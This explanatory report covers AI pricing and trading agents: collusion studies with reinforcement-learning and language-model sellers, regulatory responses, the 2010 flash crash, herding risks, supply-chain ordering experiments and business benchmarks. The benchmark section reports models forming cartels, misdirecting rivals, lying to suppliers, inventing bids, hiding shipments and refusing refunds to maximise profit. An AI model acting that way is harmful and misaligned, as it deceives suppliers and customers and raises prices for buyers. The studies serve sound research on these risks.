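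The best evidence from a real market concerns German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, had no list of the stations that bought it, so they inferred when each station adopted it from sudden changes in its pricing, such as how often it changed its price in a day. In places with two competing stations, margins (the pump price minus the wholesale cost) rose after both adopted the software but not when only one did. In a 2020 working paper version, the estimated rise was about 28% and began roughly a year after both had adopted.

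If the software had only forecast demand better, a station that adopted it alone should have gained too. Margins rose only when both stations adopted it, which fits tacit collusion better. The delay does too, since the programs would need time to learn. However, the researchers could not inspect the software, and their adoption dates are estimates. The effect on prices is also much smaller than the effect on margins. If a station makes 8 cents on a litre that sells for €1.30, a 28% higher margin raises the price by about 2 cents, or less than 2%.

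Critics of the laboratory results object that the programs learn far too slowly. Calvano and colleagues' programs typically needed hundreds of thousands of periods to settle. At one price change a minute, 850,000 periods take about 19 months, and at one a day they take more than 2,300 years. A firm could train its program in a simulation first, but the program may then learn to collude with a simulated rival that behaves differently from the real one.

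Some researchers also doubt that the programs collude at all. Lee cites work by Abada and Lambin and by den Boer and colleagues, who found that prices can look collusive simply because the programs stopped experimenting too early. Asker and colleagues found that a program's design matters too, particularly whether it also learns from estimates of what it would have earned at prices it did not charge.

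Wu and Zeevi (2026), in *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing*, model sellers that estimate demand from past sales and then charge the price that looks best, plus a small random change to keep learning. When estimating demand, an "oblivious" seller ignores its rivals' prices, while an "informed" seller includes them. In one two-seller example, the competitive price is about $1.56 and the collusive price about $2.08. When both sellers are oblivious and experiment too little, identical programs can end up near either price or somewhere between them, depending on chance.

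Wu and Zeevi prove that these high prices do not last when sellers choose their methods for profit. Oblivious sellers gain by experimenting more than their rivals, and when they all do so, prices fall to the competitive level. An informed seller also earns more than an oblivious one in the same market, so every seller does best to become informed, which also brings prices to the competitive level.

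This is a good argument against accidental collusion. It is weaker against the punishments that Calvano and colleagues found, because Wu and Zeevi's sellers consider only the next period's revenue, so they never give up profit now to discourage a later price cut. The petrol stations are also a reason for caution, because their margins rose in a real market with noisy demand. Buyers pay the higher price whether the programs punish price cuts or have merely stopped looking for better prices.

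### Language models as price-setters

A language model avoids the problem of slow learning because a firm can instruct it in plain English and use it the same day. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2026) tested such models in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*. Garra (2026) describes their design in detail in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*.

Two GPT-4 agents each ran a firm in a two-seller version of the market above, where the competitive price is about $1.47 and the monopoly price about $1.93. Each agent saw the last 100 periods of prices, along with its own sales and profits, and could leave itself notes for the next period. The agents could not communicate and did not know the demand formula. The researchers ran 21 markets of 300 periods with each of two prompts. In both prompts, they told the agent to maximise long-run profit. In one, they also warned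 it not to undermine profitability, while in the other they encouraged it to explore and mentioned that pricing below the competitor leads to more sales.

Prices ended above the competitive level with both prompts, although neither mentioned collusion. The prompt about protecting profitability led to much higher prices, often with profits close to the monopoly level. Agents given this prompt already understood that lower prices sell more, so the wording seems to have changed what they paid attention to rather than what they knew. A manager could therefore raise prices across a market with a phrase that looks like ordinary business advice.

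The agents often mentioned avoiding a price war in their notes, which suggests a reason for the higher prices. To test whether this concern affected prices, the researchers restarted finished runs from an earlier point, replacing an agent's notes with text expressing worry about a price war. The agent charged significantly more. The agents also tended to raise their prices after a rival did and lower them after a rival cut, which is consistent with reward and punishment. The main results held with newer models and when the two firms used different agents.

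Lee extended the experiment to four sellers and models from four companies: Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5 nano and a small DeepSeek model. Each was its company's cheapest model, with reasoning switched off or at its minimum. Lee tested 11 line-ups of sellers, each in 20 markets of 200 periods. Four used a single model, six had two models running two sellers each, and one had a different model for every seller. The table's profit measure is 0% at the competitive level and 100% at the monopoly level.

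| Agents running the four sellers | Average price | Share of the extra monopoly profit | Markets where prices settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | $1.91 | 79% | 19 of 20 |
| Four Gemini | $2.29 | 72% | 19 of 20 |
| Four DeepSeek | $1.51 | 24% | 14 of 20 |
| Four GPT | $2.62 | −15% | 0 of 20 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | $2.08 | 92% | 20 of 20 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | $1.56 | 33% | 16 of 20 |
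| One of each | $1.41 | 2% | 5 of 20 |

The GPT agents earned less than competitive sellers would because most of their markets drifted to prices far above the monopoly level. The agents' notes contained no profit calculations, only rules for staying near the other sellers' prices. In four of the Gemini markets, prices stopped changing at $3.00, which the agents described as a stable cooperative equilibrium. By the demand formula, only about 7 of 100 potential buyers buy at that price. Compared with the competitive outcome, buyers lose about $100 and sellers lose about $19. This combined loss is more than six times the loss under a monopoly that charges its profit-maximizing price.

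Overall, markets whose sellers used different models were not significantly less collusive than markets with a single model, although different models might be expected to find it harder to coordinate. Adding Gemini tended to raise profits, while a market with one of each model was close to competitive. These effects of particular mixes are uncertain because none stays statistically significant after a correction for testing seven mixes.

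The sellers that pushed prices up earned less than some of their rivals. Every Gemini agent opened at $3.00, and Gemini usually settled at the highest price of the three models that colluded. Its rivals charged a few cents less and took more of the customers. In mixed markets, DeepSeek earned the most, followed by Claude, Gemini and GPT. An authority that fined only the seller that led prices up would therefore miss the sellers that profited most.

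Lee's results also fit poorly with the idea that punishment holds prices up. After the first 30 periods, Gemini agents cut their price in the period after a rival newly undercut them only 22% of the time, and Claude agents 18%. Sellers would often have gained by testing a lower price, but most had stopped testing. Such high prices could collapse once one seller used a more capable model, but such a model might also be better at punishing price cuts, so it is hard to predict from these small models what stronger ones would do.

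### Warnings, damages and enforced sanctions

The simplest remedy is to tell the agents not to collude. Garra tested this and two other measures after repeating the two-seller experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1. Without any remedy, prices exceeded the competitive level in 16 of 21 markets with the prompt about protecting profitability, and in 6 of 21 with the prompt that encouraged exploration. The profitability prompt led to prices above the monopoly level in only one market. The wording of the prompt therefore affected prices again, though prices were lower than with GPT-4.

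A warning in the prompt lowered prices, but not to the competitive level. Subtracting expected damages from the agents' profits worked better, bringing prices close to competitive even with the prompt that had raised them most. Garra took this idea from Joseph Harrington's model of a cartel that may be caught. In that model, damages that grow with the overcharge lower the price the cartel finally settles on, but a fixed fine does not, because it is the same however much buyers overpay. If one cartel in five is caught and courts award three times the overcharge, each extra dollar of overcharge costs the sellers 60 cents on average. They would still keep 40 cents, so the multiple or the chance of detection would have to rise to make overcharging unprofitable.

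The largest effect came from adding a seller that set its prices at random. The other sellers then charged less than the competitive level for a market with such an entrant. An authority could not realistically run a shop with random prices, but the result suggests that making it easier for new firms to enter may lower prices more than policing the existing ones.

*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tested enforcement in a different kind of market, where two firms choose how much to produce of several goods. Agents had previously learned to divide such markets so that each firm dominated one good. The researchers compared no regulation, a written ban on collusion in the prompt, and a system that looked for signs of collusion in the market results and applied penalties from a published list. Each condition had 90 runs with various pairs of models.

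Severe collusion occurred in 50% of runs without regulation and in 5.6% with enforced penalties. The written ban gave no reliable improvement. Köbis and colleagues, by contrast, found that an explicit ban reduced cheating on die rolls. The results may differ because misreporting a die roll is a single act that an agent can recognise, while any one price or quantity may be legal. Penalties would probably reduce collusion less in practice, because a real authority sees less of the market, acts more slowly and has to prove its case. Its task would be easier with agents that discuss prices openly, as some did when they formed cartels in simulated vending businesses.

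### Competition law and individual prices

Competition law generally forbids agreements between rivals, not high prices as such. The RealPage case fits this rule because each landlord had a contract with the same vendor. But when pricing programs learn separately to keep prices high, there is no agreement to prosecute.

Two state laws make cases against shared pricing software easier. California's AB 325, in force since January 2026, covers pricing methods used by two or more businesses that draw on competitors' data. It bars businesses from using or distributing such a method as part of an agreement to restrain trade, and from coercing anyone into adopting the method's recommended prices. It also lets a lawsuit proceed without early evidence ruling out the possibility that the businesses acted independently. New York's rent-pricing law, in effect since December 2025, restricts landlords'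 use of software that combines data from several owners to recommend rents. It covers both public and private data, so it goes further than the federal settlement with RealPage.

Neither law clearly covers two shops with separate pricing programs. It is less certain how the laws apply to two shops that use the same language model and track each other's posted prices, because a court would have to decide whether they share a pricing method. Lee's markets with four Claude agents suggest that this question matters.

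Software can also raise prices for some buyers without weakening competition, by estimating what each person would pay. Suppose a single seller has a product that costs $1 to make, and three customers value it at $2.50, $1.80 and $1.20. If everyone must pay the same price, the seller earns most by charging $1.80. The first two customers buy, and the first gains 70 cents. The third goes without, which wastes 20 cents, the difference between the product's value to that customer and its cost. If the seller can charge each customer exactly what the product is worth to them, all three buy and nothing is wasted, but the seller keeps all the gains, including the first customer's 70 cents. Individual prices can therefore reduce the loss to society while leaving buyers worse off. With several competing sellers, some customers may instead get lower prices.

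American rules on personalized pricing mostly require disclosure. Since November 2025, New York has required companies to tell customers when an algorithm uses their personal data to set a price. Maryland went further in October 2026 and banned food retailers and delivery services from using personal data to charge particular customers more, according to Skadden's *FTC Proposes Enforcement Policy Statement on Personalized Pricing* (2026). In August 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) proposed that businesses disclose personalized pricing and the types of data behind it. TechSpot reports that the agency believes it has no power to ban the practice outright.

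In October 2026 the FTC opened an inquiry into Delta, Uber, Target and about six other companies. Law360's *FTC Probes Delta, Uber, Others Over Data-Driven Pricing* reports that the agency asked how they use personal data to set prices for individual customers and pay for individual workers. The calculation for pay is the reverse of the one for prices, because a platform that can estimate the least each driver would accept for a trip can offer exactly that amount.

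## Trading and ordering systems: shocks passed on to others

The pricing programs that Calvano and colleagues studied reacted to each other in a way that kept prices steady. In other settings, such reactions make a disturbance larger. A trading program sells because the price is falling, or a purchasing program orders extra because its own customer just did. Each response is reasonable given the data that program has. But the next program has data only on the response, not on what caused it, and adds another response, so a firm far from the original event can face a much larger shock.

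### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, a mutual fund company decided to sell 75,000 E-mini futures, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect the shares it held against a fall in the market. E-mini futures are contracts whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. The US futures and securities regulators, the CFTC and the SEC, investigated what followed and reported their findings in the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the main findings.

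The fund gave the job to a program at 2:32 p.m. Each minute, the program aimed to sell contracts equal to 9% of the whole market's trading volume in the previous minute, "without regard to price or time". That afternoon, volume was a poor guide to how much the market could absorb. It is normally a fair one, because a busy market usually has many buyers. But high-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within seconds and hold little for long, bought many of the fund's contracts and soon resold them, often to each other. These resales added to volume without bringing in anyone who wanted to keep the contracts.

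A simple formula shows how this can speed up the selling. Suppose other trading comes to 10,000 contracts a minute, and each contract the program sells changes hands r more times within the minute. The program's sales S then settle where

S = 0.09 × (10,000 + (1 + r) × S)

With no resales, the program sells about 990 contracts a minute. With five resales per contract, it sells about 1,960, even though no new investors have arrived. With ten, the formula gives 90,000 a minute, more than the fund's whole order, and with slightly more resales than that, sales have no stable level. The 9% is real, but the numbers for other trading and resales are invented.

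The program sold about 35,000 contracts in 13 minutes, or 2,700 a minute. High-frequency traders and other short-term intermediaries could not hold nearly that many. Kirilenko and colleagues found that their combined net holdings never exceeded 6,000 contracts, less than a tenth of the program's full order. By 2:45:28, offers to buy covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, under 1% of the level at the start of the day. At its average pace, the program would have used them up in less than half a minute.

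At that moment an automatic safeguard at the exchange paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed, and by 3:08 p.m. the contract was nearly back to its level before the fall. At its lowest that day, the Dow Jones average of 30 large companies had been almost 1,000 points, or about 9%, below the previous close.

Individual shares fared worse, because other traders had spread the fall from futures to shares by buying the cheap E-mini and selling shares. Many small investors had left stop-loss orders, which sell a share automatically once its price drops to a set level. These orders now reached a market with few buyers. Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., more than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds took place at prices at least 60% above or below their 2:40 levels.

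The exchanges later cancelled the trades furthest from the earlier price, but sales at half that price stood. Someone who sold a $40 share for $20 lost $20 to the buyer, so most of the loss was a transfer between traders. The rest was waste, which was harder to measure and included trades that people could not make at a sensible price.

Each 1% fall in the price also cost the fund about $19 million on the $1.9 billion of contracts it sold in those 13 minutes, so it had its own reason to give the program a price limit. But a limit chosen to protect only the fund would probably have been too loose, because the fund had no stake in what happened to other people's stop-loss orders.

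### The dispute over the cause

Few people doubt that the sale took place, but there is disagreement about how much it explains. In *Crash Cart* (2010), his statement on the report, CFTC commissioner Bart Chilton said there was no single culprit. Economic news from Europe had made traders nervous all day, and sellers were already having trouble finding buyers when the program started. On a calmer day, the same order might have caused only a small dip.

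The report did not name the fund. According to CNNMoney (2010), news reports widely identified it as Waddell & Reed, a Kansas asset manager, which said that it was one of perhaps 250 investors trading the contract that day and had not intended to disrupt the market. The denial is easy to believe, and the mechanism does not require such an intention. CME Group, which owns the exchange where the E-mini trades, denied that trading in the contract caused the crash. *CME Questions SEC-CFTC Flash Crash Conclusions* (2010) reproduces part of its response, which described the sale as a genuine hedge for a $75 billion portfolio. In *Flash crash report is superficial and disappointing*, Varma (2010) complained that five months of work had produced impressive graphs but few convincing explanations.

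Later research has questioned how aggressive the program was. Kirilenko and colleagues cite a study by Menkveld and Yueshen, who found that half of the program's orders were limit orders, which set a price and stay open for a buyer to accept. Such orders put less pressure on the price than orders that take whatever buyers offer. The market data firm Nanex argued that none of the fund's orders were meant to execute at once. In 2015, American prosecutors charged a British trader, Navinder Sarao, with placing large sell orders that he planned to cancel, a practice called spoofing, and said that this had contributed to the crash. He pleaded guilty the next year.

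The role of the high-frequency traders is also disputed. Kirilenko and colleagues compared their trading during the crash with the three days before and found the same pattern. In a given second, they tended to buy when the price was rising and sell when it was falling. This counts against the theory that they panicked or turned against the market. They could still have contributed to the crash, because a trading pattern that is harmless when price moves are small can add to a large one. A regulator who had inspected the selling program or the high-frequency traders the day before the crash would have had little reason to object to either.

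### Races measured in millionths of a second

High-frequency trading also has a cost on ordinary days. Suppose a trading firm offers to sell a share for £10.00, and public news then makes the share worth £10.02. The firm tries to cancel its offer while others try to accept it. Even if everyone sees the news at the same instant, the exchange handles messages one at a time, in the order they arrive. If a rival's order arrives before the cancellation, the firm loses 2p on each share. Economists call this latency arbitrage, or sniping.

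Ordinary market data does not record orders that arrive too late, so it cannot show how often this happens. For *Quantifying the high-frequency trading “arms race”*, Aquilina, Budish and O’Neill (2021) obtained every message, including the failed ones, that traders sent to the London Stock Exchange about 350 large companies over nine weeks in 2015. They counted a race whenever several traders tried to take or cancel the same offer at almost the same time and only some succeeded.

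The average company among the hundred largest had 537 races a day in its shares, about one a minute. The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 millionths of a second. In about 4% of races, the winner's message reached the exchange after the loser's, but small random delays inside the exchange's computers reversed the order. The average race was worth only about £2, and a fifth of races lost money for the winner when measured a second later. Races made up about 22% of all trading in these shares.

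Six firms won 82% of the races. They did about 80% of the trading that took up old offers but had posted only 42% of the offers taken, so much of the money moved from other firms to these six. The firms that lose money can recover some of it by quoting slightly worse prices to everyone, so pension funds and private savers pay too.

Aquilina and colleagues put this cost at about 0.005% of the value traded, or about £50 on £1 million of shares. The total cost of trading immediately, measured by the gap between the price paid and the middle of the market, was a little over £300 on the same trade, and they calculate that ending the races would cut it by 17%. They estimate that the races are worth about $5 billion a year across the world's stock markets. This figure is the least certain because it extrapolates from nine weeks of London data from 2015 to many other exchanges.

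The $5 billion that firms compete for is mostly a transfer. The waste is what they spend to win it, on microwave links, undersea cables, specialised chips and skilled engineers. Without that spending, news would reach the share price a few millionths of a second later. As with ships racing for a place in the queue outside a port, a firm that gets faster gains only what its rivals lose. Exchanges could remove the incentive to race by collecting orders for a moment and matching them together, a design called a batch auction.

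Aquilina and colleagues point out that the move to electronic markets has still made trading cheaper overall, and that most of the gain came by the mid-2000s.

### Warnings about AI agents that trade alike

The 2010 programs followed fixed rules that people had written. An agent built on a language model can read the news and decide for itself what to do. If each agent reached its own view, markets might become more varied. Central banks worry that markets could become less varied instead, because many firms may use the same few models.

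Suppose 100 firms each have a 10% chance of interpreting an ambiguous headline as a reason to sell $10 million of shares. If they decide independently, about ten of them sell, and the chance that more than 20 do is under one in a thousand. If they all use the same model and it gives them all the same interpretation, there is a 10% chance that all 100 sell and otherwise none do. Average sales are $100 million in both cases, but in the second the market sometimes has to absorb $1 billion at once. No firm could find this risk by testing its own agent, because each agent has the same 10% chance of selling in both cases.

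The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (April 2025) makes the same general point, that firms' collective behaviour can threaten the financial system even when supervisors keep the risks at each firm under control. According to the Bank's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026*, the Committee, which watches for such threats in Britain, expected the risks from AI to grow, perhaps rapidly. It asked the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates British securities markets, for more work on agents in payments and markets.

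Members of Parliament had accused the Bank of England of waiting to see what happened. The Bank disagreed and said its tests of AI risks would focus on herding that could make a sell-off worse (Reuters, *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system*, 2026). In a June speech, *Agents of change* (2026), deputy governor Sarah Breeden said the Bank is running simulations with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements to find out which features of an agent's design lead to herding. She also raised the possibility of writing public goals into trading agents' objectives, along with safeguards that could stop trading across a whole market.

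More warnings followed in November 2026. Jakubowski's *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (2026) reports that Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank's committee, said trading agents could collude, increase volatility and make it harder to find someone to trade with. The committee's assessment that month examined what happens when agents at different institutions respond to similar information or to each other (Business Quarter, *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI*, 2026). In the United States, Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr expressed concern about traders who rely on a small group of models trained on overlapping data, and he saw a similar danger in banking (EconoTimes, *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs*, 2026). An agent that moves its owner's savings at the first sign of trouble serves the owner well, but if every saver has one, a bank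 could lose its deposits faster than it can respond.

These are all forecasts. Breeden said that trading firms so far mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research, though this could change quickly. The human traders described in *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, 2026) are more sceptical. They expect the danger of rogue agents and the value of personal relationships to keep them employed for a while, though they have an obvious interest in thinking so. If they are right about the timing, regulators can still finish their simulations before many agents trade real money.

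### How orders swing more at each step of a supply chain

Supply chains amplify shocks more slowly than markets do. Suppose customers buy 100 units a week from a retailer, which orders from a wholesaler, which orders from a factory. Each firm aims to hold stock equal to its latest week's sales. Orders and goods arrive within the week. From week 2 on, customers buy 110 units a week.

| Units | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 | Week 5 |
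|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers buy | 100 | 110 | 110 | 110 | 110 |
| Retailer orders | 100 | 120 | 110 | 110 | 110 |
| Wholesaler orders | 100 | 140 | 100 | 110 | 110 |
| Factory makes | 100 | 180 | 60 | 120 | 110 |

In week 2, the retailer orders 110 units to replace what it sold and 10 more to raise its stock. The wholesaler takes this order for 120 as the new level of demand and orders 140, which includes 20 to raise its own stock. The factory does the same and makes 180. A 10% rise in customer purchases has led the factory to make 80% more, and a week later it cuts production by two thirds. This growth in order swings from retailer to supplier is called the bullwhip effect.

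Each firm in the example treats the latest order it receives as a forecast of demand. This is the first of four causes that Hau Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang identified in 1997. The second is batching. A retailer with steady sales of 100 a week may order 400 every fourth week to fill a truck, so the wholesaler receives orders of 400, 0, 0 and 0. The third is rationing. If a supplier delivers half of each order during a shortage, a retailer that needs 100 units will order 200, and the supplier may expand to meet demand that does not exist. The fourth is price changes. A buyer that buys three weeks' stock during a discount orders nothing for the next two weeks.

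A procurement agent that minimises purchase cost has an incentive to fill trucks and buy at a discount, since both lower the price per unit. This makes its orders irregular, and the factory bears much of the cost through overtime one week and idle machines the next. The factory could charge more for irregular orders, but its only contract is with the wholesaler, so it can't directly charge the retailer whose orders started the swing.

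People cause the bullwhip effect even when none of these four reasons applies. In the beer game, a classroom exercise that researchers have used for decades, each player runs one firm in a chain and orders from the next. Croson and Donohue set up a version in which players knew how demand varied and had no reason to batch, hoard or wait for discounts. Orders still varied more at each step up the chain. One explanation is that players forget about the stock they have ordered but not yet received (their supply line) and so order it again.

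### Four firms run by language models

*MANGO Arena* (Amar, November 2026) tested whether language models do any better. Four agents each ran one company in a supply chain with a retailer, a distributor, a factory and a supplier. Each game lasted 12 periods. Customers wanted 12 units a period, give or take 3, and new orders normally took three periods to arrive. Each agent saw its own stock, cash and recent history, and could post a short public message each period. In half of the games, a fire stopped the supplier's production for three periods.

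Amar compared three small models, run with little reasoning effort, to two simple rules. One rule passes on each incoming order unchanged. The other is a textbook method that keeps stock at a target based on a forecast. The table shows the variance of each company's orders divided by the variance of customer demand, in games without a fire. A value of 1 means that orders vary as much as demand does.

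| Who places the orders | Retailer | Distributor | Factory | Supplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule that passes orders on | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Textbook rule | 5.8 | 13.9 | 33.2 | 40.9 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 17.5 | 30.0 | 65.1 | 130.4 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 7.0 | 11.7 | 10.7 | 52.4 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 12.7 | 16.6 | 17.1 | 13.1 |

Including the games with a fire, the models' order variance was 7 to 25 times the variance of demand at the retailer and 13 to 179 times at the supplier. Most of this excess variance came from batching, or placing large orders less often. One typical retailer run by Luna ordered 0, 18, 18, 18, 12, 0, 0, 24, 24, 0, 12 and 0 units. These orders have a variance of about 91, compared with at most about 9 for customer demand. DeepSeek and Luna ordered nothing in 39% to 60% of their decisions, although the game had no delivery fee or discount that would make large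 orders cheaper.

The agents rarely tried to spend money they did not have, and Amar's keyword search found no proposals for secret payments. They mostly used the message board to share their stock, orders and forecasts, but the swings persisted. The retailers' customers would hardly have noticed, because they got at least 94% of what they wanted in every game. The trouble was further up the chain, and in five of six comparisons the four companies together ended up with less money than under the simple rules.

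Amar's most useful result may be that her numbers can change greatly when a game is replayed with the same model, instructions and customer demand. In one replay, the variance ratio at Luna's supplier rose from 8 to 134 only because the model answered differently. The fire seemed to make little difference to Luna's factory in the first set of games, but in the second it seemed to make the swings there about six times as large. Three demand sequences per condition are too few to be confident in either conclusion. The replays did confirm that DeepSeek and Luna both amplify demand at every step, and that DeepSeek does so more than the textbook rule.

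Technical failures affected the results too. In the first round, 22 of DeepSeek's 288 calls failed, and the software recorded each as an order for zero units. Amar later separated these failures from real decisions, but a supplier in an actual supply chain could not, because it would see an order for zero units whether a customer's agent had crashed or the customer needed nothing that week.

### Paying for a typhoon warning

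A second experiment from November 2026, reported in *How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings* (Joo, Cheon and Lee, 2026), gave the agents a more specific shock. A retailer buys from a wholesaler, which buys from an importer, which buys from an overseas factory through a port. On day 11, all four companies learn that a typhoon has a 50% chance of closing the port for three days from day 17. On day 15, an update changes the chance to 70% or 30%. Orders take four days to arrive, so the importer must order on days 11 and 12 to build up stock before the port might close.

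A closure keeps about 12 units from the importer, so the expected shortage at the first warning is 6. The researchers tested various rules over 1,000 sequences of customer demand. Under the best rule, the importer added half the expected shortage to its stock and the other three companies did nothing, which lowered the whole chain's cost by about 1%. When all four companies added the full expected shortage, cost rose by about 10%. In that case, the retailer and wholesaler drained the importer's stock just before the importer needed it.

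Joo and colleagues then let language models run the chain on ten of the demand sequences, with and without the warnings. For runs where the storm was heading for the port according to the update, the second column compares the models' extra orders with those of a rule that adds the full expected shortage at the importer only.

| Model running all four companies | Extra orders, relative to the rule | Average rise in cost from the warnings | Sequences where cost rose |
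|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 0.9 times | 3% | 5 of 10 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.8 times | 4% | 7 of 10 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.3 times | 7% | 10 of 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 2.4 times | 16% | 10 of 10 |

Every chain did worse on average with the warnings than without them, though for Terra and Sol the difference could be chance. Sol, Opus and Sonnet overreacted, and in those chains even the retailer and wholesaler stocked up. False alarms account for 83% of Terra's losses and 90% of Sol's, but less than half of the two Claude models' losses, because those models also lost money when the port really closed.

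Sonnet lost far more than Opus despite ordering less extra stock, because of when it ordered and what it ignored. Opus placed more of its extra orders in the first two days and cut back while the port was closed, whereas Sonnet ordered more during the closure, when nothing could get through. Like the human players, Sonnet also neglected the supply line, and at the retailer and factory it even tended to order more when more stock was already on its way. When the port closed as predicted, Sonnet's wholesaler kept ordering goods that the importer could not replace. The importer's backlog, measured as units owed times days late, rose from 64 to 191.

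The four agents were all told to minimise the cost of the whole chain, so their objective included the importer's losses. But they could not see the other companies' stock and orders. A wholesaler that takes the importer's losses into account may still use up the importer's stock if it cannot see how much is left, so a better objective would not have been enough. In Amar's game, by contrast, each company's score was based only on its own cash and stock.

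Unlike in Amar's experiment, orders in all four of Joo and colleagues' chains varied less than customer demand in normal weather, so the bullwhip effect is not inevitable when language models place orders. Joo and colleagues' models were larger than Amar's and had exact information about how demand varied. Demand in the typhoon game was also more erratic relative to its average, which makes a given swing in orders look smaller by comparison. Both studies are simulations with few runs and one set of instructions, so they are better evidence of how ordering agents can fail than of how often real ones will.

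A firm could run similar checks on its own agent before letting it place orders. Joo and colleagues recommend testing the agent with false alarms as well as real closures, and checking that it orders less when more stock is already on its way. They also suggest showing each agent a single total for its stock on hand and on order, minus what it owes, but they have not yet tested whether this would stop the agent from ordering the same goods twice.

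## What tests of AI agents measure and find

Joo and colleagues could see who lost money in their typhoon experiment because they added up the costs of all four companies. Most tests of AI agents in business record only how much the agent earns for its owner. An agent that earns $1,000 by finding a cheaper supplier gets the same score as one that earns $1,000 by refusing refunds.

### A year with a vending machine

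The best-known of these tests has a language model run a simulated vending machine. *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025) introduced it mainly to test whether a model could keep a simple business going for months. Every model had some runs that went off course, for example because the model misread a delivery schedule or forgot an order.

Andon Labs, the company behind the test, has since made a harder version, *Vending-Bench 2*, in which a model starts with $500 and has a simulated year to make money. It searches the internet for suppliers and negotiates with them by email. Some suppliers try to overcharge it, and unhappy customers write to ask for refunds. According to the prompt, the model's performance depends "solely on your bank account balance" at the end of the year. In Vending-Bench Arena, a competitive version, several models run machines at the same location and can email and trade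 with each other, but each still gets its own score.

Andon Labs finds the harm to others only because it also reads the models' emails, notes and reasoning. It counts a false statement as a lie only if the model could see the true figure or its reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose.

In February 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 earned more than its competitors. Futurism reports that it deliberately sent rivals to expensive suppliers and formed a cartel that raised the price of bottled water to $3. It also avoided paying refunds, according to TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business*. Three months later, Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported that the newer model behaved better but made less money. It joined fewer cartels and, as far as the researchers could find, deceived nobody. In June, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*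 (2026) described the next model's behaviour as a step back towards that of the earlier models.

The table adds later results, mainly from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). Details of Opus 5's supplier bids and refunds come from TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*.

| Model | Average balance after a year alone | Reported conduct |
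|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,017 | Formed a cartel, misdirected rivals, avoided refunds |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Proposed or joined cartels in all six competitive games, invented supplier bids, ignored refund complaints |
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | No cartels, but lied to suppliers and kept goods it had not paid for |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | No cartels, but lied to suppliers and rivals, hid duplicate shipments and refused most refunds |
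| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | No cartels, but lied to suppliers and refused refunds |

A model can stop one kind of misconduct and continue with another. Opus 5.5 considered and rejected collusion about thirty times. But in one run, after its supplier refused to cut the price of a soda from $1.35 to $1.00, it falsely told a second supplier that it was currently paying $1.00, and the second supplier matched that price. On 1,000 cans the agent would save $350, which would look like good purchasing in its bank balance.

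Much of this harm is a transfer to the agent's owner. The supplier loses roughly what the owner gains from the lower price, and the customer with a stale snack loses the refund that the owner keeps. False quotes also create some waste, because suppliers who have received them will be slower to believe honest buyers. Cartels add more waste by pricing some customers out of the market.

Misconduct does not seem necessary for high profits, since Astra earned the most without lying. An earlier model, GPT-5.5, refunded every customer with a faulty item, while Claude Opus 4.7 received hundreds of refund requests and paid none. But the published balances do not separate honest earnings from money gained by lying or withholding refunds, so a firm choosing between two agents can't compare their honest earnings.

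### Swapping one agent for a rule

In matched replacement, researchers run a market with the agent in it, run it again with a reference policy in the agent's place, and compare the results for the agent's company and for all the others. The comparison can show how everyone else would have fared with a different agent in charge, which researchers can't learn from reading emails, although emails can reveal a lie.

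*CEO Arena* (Yan, Huo and colleagues, 2026) used this method in a market of eight simulated companies that sell similar products for 500 days. Each company starts with $500,000 in cash. Once a week, its agent sets prices, stock levels and budgets for marketing, service and product development. The company's score is the value of its cash and stock at the end minus their value at the start.

Let b be the score of the company that the agent runs, and r the combined score of its seven rivals. The market's total is b + r. The researchers then put a fixed rule in the agent's seat and repeat the simulation with the same seed, the number that determines random events such as swings in demand. The company now scores b₀, the rivals score r₀, and the total is b₀ + r₀. Subtracting one total from the other gives

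(b + r) − (b₀ + r₀) = (b − b₀) + (r − r₀)

The left side is the market difference. On the right, b − b₀ is the private difference, or what the owner gains by using the agent instead of the rule, and r − r₀ is the effect on rivals. Rivals can react differently in the two runs, so r − r₀ includes the results of those reactions.

Yan and colleagues did this for eight language models with three seeds each. These are the average results for five of them:

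| Agent, compared with the rule | Its own company | Seven rivals together | All eight companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +$132,000 | −$221,000 | −$90,000 |
| GPT-6 Astra | +$116,000 | +$350,000 | +$467,000 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | +$23,000 | +$134,000 | +$157,000 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | −$53,000 | +$109,000 | +$56,000 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | −$55,000 | −$518,000 | −$573,000 |

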